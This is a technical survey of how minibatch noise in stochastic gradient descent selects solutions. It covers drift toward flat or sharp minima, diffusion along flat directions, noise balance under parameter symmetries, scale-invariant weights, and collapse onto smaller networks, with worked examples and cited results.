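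When η is fixed instead of taken to zero, the argument also requires the parameters to settle across the valley much faster than they drift along it. Every curved direction therefore needs a relaxation time, 1/(2ηλ), far shorter than the time scale of the drift. Trained networks have very many nearly flat directions that may not meet this condition. Damian and colleagues' proof handles small curvatures directly and shows that they add little error, but only for label noise.

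### Where the drift ends

Li and colleagues also apply their theorem to a linear model to show how flatness can affect the learned function. Each of the model's d weights is written as u² − v², with u and v trainable. If the inputs have random entries of ±1, tr H is proportional to the sum of u² + v² over all the weights. For a given weight w, the smallest possible value of u² + v² is |w|. Minimising tr H therefore minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours solutions with many zeros.

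If only κ of the true weights are non-zero and η is small enough, SGD with label noise recovers them from almost every starting point, using a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. Gradient descent from a very large initialisation hardly changes the parameters relative to their size, so the model behaves like one that is linear in them. For Gaussian inputs, its expected error is then at least 1 − n/d times the squared length of the true weight vector, which is 90% of that squared length with n = 1,000 examples and d = 10,000 weights.

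*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) finds that two-layer linear networks similarly escape this near-linear regime, and traces this to oscillations that the label noise causes in the second layer. It leaves open the cases of nonlinear activations and classification.

For some nonlinear networks, the drift leads SGD toward the flattest minimum on the valley floor. In *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this for two-layer networks with a fixed second layer and linearly independent inputs, which means there can be no more examples than input dimensions. From any starting point, SGD with label noise and a small enough learning rate comes arbitrarily close to the global minimum of tr H on the floor, in a number of steps that grows as 1/(η²σ²).

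At this minimum, every neuron receives the same total input for a given example. Each neuron's contribution to tr H is a convex function of its contribution to the output, so the sum is smallest when each neuron contributes an equal share of the target. The learned features therefore have rank one, which is the simplest possible solution.

The convexity requires an activation function whose first and third derivatives are positive, such as x³ + x, and the proof also relies on another condition on the derivatives. ReLU doesn't meet these requirements. In experiments with more examples than input dimensions, where the theorem doesn't apply, the neurons gathered into a few groups instead of one.

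### When the drift leads to sharper minima

In all of these results, either the network has one output or the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solve a deep linear network with several outputs in which SGD can end up at arbitrarily sharp minima. The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise that may be stronger on some outputs than others.

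Xu and colleagues assume that, among all global minima, SGD selects the one with the smallest gradient fluctuation, which is the mean squared length of the minibatch gradient. If the noise is independent and equally strong on every output, the fluctuation is proportional to tr H, so the selected minimum is the flattest one. If the noise is unequal, the fluctuation weights each output by its noise variance, whereas tr H weights all outputs equally, so the selected minimum is sharper than the flattest one. Its sharpness does not depend on the initialisation and grows without limit as the noise becomes more unequal.

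This happens, for example, in a two-layer network with two inputs and two outputs that learns to copy its input, when the labels of output 2 are much noisier than those of output 1. The errors of output 2 disturb the second-layer weights in proportion to the activity of the hidden units, so SGD can reduce this disturbance by making the hidden activity smaller. On the path to output 1, it can do so with almost no increase in loss by shrinking the first-layer weight and enlarging the second-layer weight to match. The large second-layer weight makes the loss steep in the first layer, but that direction has little noise because the labels of output 1 are nearly clean.

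If both outputs are equally noisy, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a tr H of 8 at the selected minimum, which is the lowest possible value. It gives 18.7 if the label errors of one output are 10 times as large as those of the other, and 146 if they are 100 times as large.

This does not contradict the drift that Li and colleagues derived. In the two-output network, the noise variance in each steep direction is the curvature multiplied by the label-noise variance of one output. The drift therefore reduces the sum of the curvatures weighted by these label-noise variances, and it stops at the same minimum that the fluctuation rule gives. The two accounts differ only in their assumptions about the labels. With equal noise on every output, SGD drifts to flatter minima. With unequal noise, it may increase the curvature where there is little noise if that lowers the curvature where there is a lot.

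The fluctuation rule is less general than the drift formula. Suppose two training examples have the losses ½h(x)y² + ky and ½h(x)y² − ky. On the valley floor (y = 0), each example's gradient has length k at every x, so the fluctuation is constant and the rule predicts no drift along the floor. With independently sampled batches of one example, SGD still drifts toward smaller h, by η²k²h′/(4h) per step. The rule comes from the same kind of modified loss that Smith and colleagues derived for shuffled data and small learning rates. Xu and colleagues adopt it as an assumption, and it does not describe how fast SGD reaches the selected minimum.

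Experiments by Xu and colleagues support the main prediction beyond linear networks. In multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers trained on regression and classification tasks, final tr H was higher when the label noise was more unequal. It levelled off when the noise was extremely unequal, which they attribute to the limited length of the runs. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the sharpening stopped. This rules out the better-known form of sharpening as the cause, because that form also occurs without minibatch noise.

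Xu and colleagues suggest that the same effect may occur in language models, since common words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. They did not test this on a language model trained on ordinary text.

With general minibatch noise, the drift need not minimise any fixed quantity. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) describes each step of the drift as descending a weighted sum of the curvatures, where each curvature is weighted by how widely the noise spreads the parameters in its direction. These weights are held fixed during a step but change as the parameters move. With label noise on a single output, the weights are equal everywhere, so the drift descends tr H. On an elliptical valley floor, for example, this drift leads to the ends of the long axis, where the walls are least steep.

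Damian and colleagues constructed a case with six parameters and 13 training examples in which the weights keep changing. Some of the examples contradict each other, so SGD never fits them all. Two parameters must lie on a circle, and the other four fluctuate around zero. How strongly each of the four fluctuates depends on the position on the circle, and the fluctuations push the position toward lower curvature in the directions that fluctuate most. As the position moves, different directions fluctuate most, and the push always points further around the circle. In simulations, minibatch SGD circled in the same direction for the whole run.

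## How noise that varies along a flat direction selects solutions

When the walls of a valley vary in steepness, noise across the valley pushes the parameters steadily along the floor. Noise along the floor doesn't push them in either direction on average, but if its strength varies from place to place, it can still make them more likely to end up at some positions than others.

### Parameters gather where the noise is weak

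Take a flat interval with a wall at each end, and let c(x) be the noise variance along it at position x. One SGD step then has mean zero and variance η²c(x). Half of this variance is the diffusion coefficient, D(x) = ½η²c(x), which measures how fast a group of runs spreads out from x.

To find the stationary density p(x), divide the interval into narrow cells. At each step some of the runs in a cell move to a neighbouring cell, equally many to the left and to the right, and the share that moves is proportional to D(x). The traffic from one cell to the next is therefore proportional to D(x)p(x) in the cell that the runs leave. Traffic in the two directions balances only if D(x)p(x) is the same in every cell, so

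p(x) ∝ 1/D(x).

Runs spend more time where the noise is weak because they leave noisy places sooner. If the standard deviation of the noise is ten times as large in the right half of the interval as in the left, D is 100 times as large there, and a run spends about 1% of its time in the right half. The even spread under absolute error with conflicting labels and the Cauchy distribution under combined slope and curvature noise both follow from this rule.

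If the noise variance D falls to zero at some point, the parameters can get stuck there. Because a variance cannot be negative, a smooth D grows at most quadratically with distance near that point. The integral of 1/D around the point is therefore infinite, and all the probability ends up there.

This happens in the earlier model with weights cos x and sin x, whose two training examples give the same average loss at every angle x. With B = 1, each step has length (η/2) sin 2x and is equally likely to go in either direction. The noise vanishes at every multiple of 90 degrees, where one of the two weights is zero. At η = 0.1, a run close to such a point typically reduces its distance by a factor of e every 200 steps. The average angle over many runs stays constant, so two thirds of runs that start at 30 degrees end at 0 degrees and one third end at 90 degrees. SGD therefore always finds a solution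 with a zero weight, although the average loss is no lower there.

If the data is reshuffled each epoch, the solution SGD selects is no longer random. The two steps of an epoch nearly cancel, leaving a drift of −(η²/4) sin 4x toward points where the noise is weaker. With reshuffling at η = 0.1, every run that starts at 30 degrees ends at 0 degrees.

### Why the Itô reading suits SGD

If the noise strength changes over the length of a jump, a continuous-time model must specify which position sets it. *Learning Stochastic Optimal Policies via Gradient Descent* (2021) explains that the Itô convention uses the position before the jump, and the Stratonovich convention uses the mean of the positions before and after. On a flat floor, the stationary density is proportional to 1/D under Itô and 1/√D under Stratonovich. In the example with two halves, the noisy half would hold 9% of the probability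 under Stratonovich, compared with 1% under Itô.

SGD computes the minibatch gradient at the current parameters before moving. If it draws each minibatch independently, the average step on a flat floor is zero at every point, which is the Itô case. *Multiplicative Lévy processes* (2009) gives a matching rule of thumb that the Itô convention suits noise made of clearly separated pulses and the Stratonovich convention suits noise with a finite correlation time. Shuffling correlates the minibatches within an epoch, so the 1/D rule does not apply unchanged to SGD with shuffling.

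### Noise along and across an uneven valley

Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, combine noise along a valley floor with noise across it. Their valley is again ½h(x)y², where h(x) is the curvature of the walls, and they define its flatness as F(x) = 1/√h(x). They measure time as the number of steps multiplied by η. In these units, the diffusion coefficient is Δ = ηc/2 across the valley, where c is the noise variance in that direction, and Δ/κ along the floor. The anisotropy κ is the ratio of the noise variance across the valley to that along the floor. Both Δ and κ are constants, and the two noises are independent.

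At each x, the displacement y quickly settles to a variance of ΔF². The resulting push along the floor is ΔF′/F, toward flatter places, while the noise along the floor spreads the parameters out again. These two effects balance when the density over x is proportional to F(x)^κ. Yang and colleagues express the result as an effective loss, defined so that the density over x and y is proportional to exp(−L_eff/Δ):

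L_eff = ½h(x)y² + Δ(1 − κ) ln F(x).

For κ > 1, the added term is lower where the valley is flatter. With κ = 10, a place twice as flat is about 1,000 times as likely. With κ = 1, the added term vanishes and the effective loss equals the ordinary loss.

Δ multiplies the added term but also divides the effective loss in the exponent, so the two effects cancel when the floor is perfectly flat. Stronger noise with the same anisotropy then moves the parameters to flatter places sooner but doesn't strengthen the final preference for them. The overall strength of the noise affects the outcome when the floor slopes.

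Yang and colleagues construct each minibatch loss by shifting the full loss by a small random amount, which makes the noise covariance proportional to the square of the Hessian. The shifts have variance 2σ, which in real training would be inversely proportional to the batch size. The wall curvature is h(x) = 8 − 2x² + x⁴, so the valley is flattest at x = ±1. A weak extra term, 4εx², slopes the valley floor so that the loss is lowest at x = 0, where the walls are slightly steeper.

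Near x = 0, the valley floor pulls the parameters back with a force of 8εx, and noise across the valley pushes them away with a force of about 16ησx. The push is stronger if ησ exceeds ε/2. At ε = 0.001 and η = 0.04, the predicted critical σ is 0.0125, and the simulations gave 0.0105.

Simulated SGD settled at the global minimum when the noise was below the critical level. Stronger noise moved it to flatter places, and very strong noise made it diverge. SGD took longest to reach its final position near the transition, where the two forces almost cancel. A numerical solution for the full density in x and y also showed steady circulating probability currents, which cannot occur in thermal equilibrium.

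These checks all use the two-parameter model, not a trained network. The model's noise along the floor is also extremely weak. At ε = 0.001 and ησ = 0.001, the formula for κ gives about 110,000, so the push almost entirely determines the position. For noise that varies along the floor, the paper's general solution omits the factor 1/D(x) that its own Itô equation implies, but this makes little difference at such high anisotropy.

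### Hopping between valleys until training freezes

In real networks, SGD may also end up in one of several separate valleys. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined when it settles into one. They trained a multilayer perceptron on MNIST with SGD and restarted it from many checkpoints with full-batch gradient descent. Without minibatch noise, each restarted run descended into the valley around its checkpoint, so its end point showed which valley SGD occupied at that time.

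The researchers treated two end points as similar if the networks misclassified mostly the same test images. Reordering the hidden units does not affect this comparison. Early checkpoints led to different solutions, but from a certain point on, which they call the freezing time, all checkpoints led to similar ones. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than the step at which SGD first classified every training image correctly.

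Until the freezing time, later checkpoints led to flatter solutions with lower test loss. The measure of flatness was the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. Part of the increase in flatness came from rescaling between layers, which changes the curvature but not the function. Some of the rest may reflect more confident predictions rather than a move to a different valley, because the networks used cross-entropy loss, whose curvature falls as confidence rises.

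Yang and colleagues then varied the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting from the same initial weights. The freezing time, measured as the number of steps times η, increased with η/B. Stronger noise also made the end points more scattered and, on average, flatter. Test accuracy varied only weakly across settings, though the best accuracy among the 20 runs improved with stronger noise.

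They explain the results with a model of two valleys that move apart and flatten during training as the barrier between them grows. The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so runs in the flatter valley receive less noise and escape less often. If the valleys did not change, stronger noise would weaken this preference by making escape from both easier. But stronger noise also keeps runs moving between the valleys for longer, until the valleys differ more. In 2,000 simulations per setting, with half started on each side, the share that ended in the flatter valley rose with noise.

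Their simulations follow the Itô convention, but their continuous-time equation does not. On a flat floor, the equation would give an even density regardless of D. Under the Itô convention, the density would be inversely proportional to D, and so higher on the flatter side of the ridge between the valleys. Correcting the equation would therefore strengthen the preference for the flatter valley.

### Noise balances the factors of a product

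Symmetry creates flat directions along which there is no minibatch noise, but noisy training still moves the parameters along them. Suppose the loss depends on two weights only through their product uw, and let G be the minibatch gradient with respect to that product. The derivation of Hofmann's identity for label noise uses only the chain rule, so the identity extends to any such loss. Each step multiplies u² − w² by exactly 1 − η²G², whatever the order of the minibatches.

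The difference |u² − w²| shrinks because SGD takes finite steps along the gradient, which is always tangent to a hyperbola on which u² − w² is constant. Infinitely small steps would follow that curve, but a straight step of finite length leaves it on the side where |u² − w²| is smaller. Minibatch noise keeps G² positive and so drives u² toward w². The gradient noise has variance proportional to w² on u and to u² on w, so the two variances are equal once u² = w².

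This balancing is slow. If G has variance 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, as in the earlier worked example, and η = 0.1, the imbalance takes about 320,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its initial value. Weight decay of strength 5 × 10⁻⁴ shrinks it by the same factor in about 10,000 steps.

In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) compared three algorithms on the loss (uwx − y)² with noisy labels. They tracked u² − w², which varies along a flat direction of this loss. SGD brought it to zero, and gradient descent without noise conserved it. When they added Gaussian noise of equal strength to both weights, it spread without limit.

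If u and w are vectors, such as the outgoing and incoming weights of a ReLU unit, one step changes ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² by η²(‖g_u‖² − ‖g_w‖²), where g_u and g_w are the minibatch gradients. Scaling u up and w down by the same factor makes g_u smaller and g_w larger, which slows the growth of ‖u‖² relative to ‖w‖². The difference stops changing on average when the average squared gradients are equal. In a ReLU network with 200 hidden units, Ziyin and colleagues found that the noise in the two layers balanced closely, but the norms balanced only approximately.

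Balance leaves one variable, the product v = uw, and the noise in it vanishes at v = 0. In continuous time, its stationary density is 1/D multiplied by a factor for the pull of the loss. Noise concentrates the density at zero, and the pull of the loss moves v toward the correct value. Noise wins if

η/B > E[xy]/Var[xy],

where E is the average over the data. Both weights then collapse to zero and the model learns nothing. For standard Gaussian inputs x and targets y = x + error, the limit is η/B = 0.33 if the errors have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.0098 if it is 10. The loss at zero is higher than at the minimum, so this selection works directly against training.

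### Weights whose length does not matter

Normalisation layers rescale the activity inside a network, so multiplying the weights before them by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. The loss depends only on the direction of such a weight vector w, and every minibatch gradient g is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, one step gives

‖w‖² at the next step = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

The squared norm can only grow. A longer vector turns through a smaller angle when it moves by the same distance, so the gradient is inversely proportional to the norm. If g₁² is the mean squared gradient at unit norm, ‖w‖² therefore grows by η²g₁²/‖w‖² per step. When g₁² stays constant,

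‖w‖⁴ after t steps ≈ ‖w‖⁴ at the start + 2η²g₁²t,

so the squared norm grows as the square root of time. Each step turns the weights through an angle of about ηg₁/‖w‖², which shrinks as the norm grows. The growth thus acts like a decaying learning rate, and noise rearranges the solution less and less.

Weight decay stops this growth. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, derives the exact balance for SGD:

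(2γ − γ²) × average ‖w‖² = η² × average ‖g‖²,

where γ = ημ is the fraction by which weight decay of strength μ shrinks the weights at each step. It follows that each step turns the weights by about √(2ημ) radians, however large the gradients are at unit norm. With η = 0.1, g₁ = 1 and a starting norm of 1, the two cases develop as follows:

| Steps | Squared norm, no weight decay | Angle per step (radians) | Squared norm, μ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Angle per step (radians) |
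|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.022 | 4.3 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 0.007 | 9.3 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 45 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.010 |

Here, weight decay keeps the direction of the weights noisy. It does not penalise any particular function, because the length of the weights has no effect on the output.

Itin also proves that the learning rate and the weight decay matter only through their product. If we multiply the learning rate by α, divide the weight decay by α and multiply the initial weights by √α, the same minibatches produce the same sequence of weight directions. The norm identity needs no assumption about sampling, but splitting the squared gradient into average and noise parts requires independent minibatches. Real normalisation layers add a small constant for numerical stability, so the symmetry is only approximate.

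### One equilibrium for each symmetry

The product and the normalised weights are two cases of a theorem in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024). The theorem covers symmetries generated by a symmetric matrix A, where moving θ a small distance along Aθ leaves the loss on every example unchanged. The minibatch gradient g is then always perpendicular to Aθ, and expanding the square shows that one step changes θᵀAθ by exactly η²gᵀAg. For the product, A has diagonal entries 1 and −1, and θᵀAθ is u² − w². For normalised weights, A is the identity matrix and θᵀAθ is the squared norm.

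Moving one way along the symmetry weakens the noise in the directions where A has positive eigenvalues and strengthens it where they are negative, and moving the other way does the reverse. The average change in θᵀAθ therefore falls steadily from one end of the flat curve to the other and can be zero at only one point. Noise drives the parameters from anywhere on the curve toward this point, which Ziyin and colleagues call the noise equilibrium. If all eigenvalues of A are positive, as for normalised weights, the equilibrium lies at infinity unless weight decay brings it closer.

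The theorem requires minibatch noise, which vanishes at interpolating minima, where the model fits every training example exactly. Ziyin and colleagues consider this case irrelevant to large language models, which have more training text than they can fit. But it applies to the small image classifiers used in most of the measurements, which fit all their training examples.

Two-layer tanh networks have the symmetry only approximately, but in tests, the balance between their layers after 10,000 SGD steps matched the prediction for linear networks. Gradient descent from the same kind of initialization led to a different internal representation. In deep linear networks trained on MNIST, SGD brought the norms of all the intermediate layers to the same value, even when the norms differed at the start.

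The equilibrium is not always the flattest point. For two-layer linear networks, its position depends on how the inputs and the label errors vary across dimensions, and for some data SGD moved toward sharper solutions. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' result for unequal label noise.

### Collapse onto smaller networks

Noise can also remove parts of a network. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (*Stochastic Collapse*, 2023) study invariant sets, which are regions of parameter space that SGD cannot leave once inside, whatever the minibatches and learning rate. In one kind, a hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. If the activation function passes through the origin, the unit's gradients are zero too. In another kind, two units in the same layer have identical weights, so they receive identical gradients and remain identical.

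At a small distance z from such a set, the gradient noise is proportional to z. If the loss has curvature λ in this direction and the noise variance is Γz², the earlier Lyapunov condition for curvature noise alone applies. For small η, SGD is attracted to the set if

λ > −ηΓ/2.

Since λ can be negative, SGD can collapse onto a saddle or even a local maximum of the loss. When there are many directions, Chen and colleagues prove only a sufficient condition for collapse, and they prove it for a continuous-time version of SGD.

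They looked for collapse in two convolutional networks, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced the ReLU activation with the smoother GELU because ReLU has extra symmetries that would complicate the test. After at least 100,000 steps, several layers contained large groups of units with nearly identical weights, and units with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights. They counted units as identical if their weights differed by no more than 10% of their norms. By this measure, larger learning rates generally left fewer independent units. In VGG-16, the share of independent units fell sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. Changing the batch size had no simple effect, although the condition above predicts more collapse with smaller batches.

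### Sticky degeneracies

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* studies models whose prediction is a polynomial in one or two parameters multiplied by the input. In these models the noise covariance at a critical point is proportional to the Hessian, so a flat direction has no noise there. In one experiment, SGD moved along a flat line to the point where the loss was flattest. In another, the line was flat in both directions, and the runs stopped on it at a constant distance from the flattest point.

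The difference comes from how the noise varies near the line. When the prediction is pq and the labels are random with mean zero, label noise moves q off the line q = 0, and the gradient of the loss then pushes p toward zero. If the prediction is pq² instead, the gradient with respect to q contains a factor of q, so the noise in q vanishes on the line. The runs then collapse onto the line by the mechanism just described, and p stops moving as q approaches zero.

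The second case differs from Bayesian inference, which would concentrate on the flattest point as the amount of data grows. *Degeneracies are sticky* relates this to singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian models with flat directions. The theory's predictions may not apply directly to SGD.

The post notes that its models are tiny and linear in the input, and that its input data are Gaussian. Large language models also rarely train to a critical point. Where the slopes on single examples cancel, the proportionality fails and Mulayoff and Michaeli's random walk applies. Even without noise along a flat direction, noise in a steep direction can move the parameters, as in the post's first experiment. In a network with thousands of steep directions, a minimum that is flat in every direction is unlikely.

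### When the selection helps generalisation

Balancing the factors of a product can change which learning rates are stable, but it cannot improve test accuracy by itself because it does not change the network's function. In a small matrix factorisation problem, Ziyin and colleagues found that SGD diverged if it started at a learning rate of 0.008. After 5,000 steps at 0.001, it remained stable at 0.008 because noise had reduced the curvature.

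SGD runs gather where minibatch noise is weak, whether or not the solutions there generalise. A network that fits all its training examples exactly has no minibatch noise, even if it has memorised wrong labels.

Collapse helps when the parts it removes would have fitted noise. Chen and colleagues show this for a two-layer linear network that learns from a simpler network with noisy outputs. Under their assumptions about the noise and the initial weights, the data split into independent modes, each with a strength s. For gradient noise of amplitude ζ, a mode collapses to zero if

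s < ηζ²/2.

In this problem, weak modes consist mostly of noise, and training with more gradient noise produced a lower test loss after a drop in the learning rate.

The condition may also explain why a long period at a high learning rate can help even after the loss has stopped improving. With ζ = 1, modes weaker than 0.05 collapse at η = 0.1, and those weaker than 0.005 collapse at η = 0.01. A mode of strength 0.03 therefore shrinks at the higher rate and grows again after the rate drops. If the first phase lasts 10,000 steps, the mode typically shrinks by a factor of e⁴⁰ and takes about 80,000 steps at the lower rate to recover. The network still learns stronger modes, which are not suppressed in this way, but makes little use of the weak ones.

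In VGG-16 and ResNet models trained at a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy levelled off after 10,000 steps. Training longer at 0.1 before dropping the rate to 0.01 still gave higher final test accuracy and left fewer independent units. The experiment varied when the rate dropped but did not directly control the number of independent units, so another effect of the longer first phase could also have improved accuracy.

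The same mechanism is harmful if a weak mode carries real signal. In the example above, a real pattern of strength 0.03 would be missing from the network for most of those 80,000 steps, and would never appear if the learning rate stayed at 0.1.
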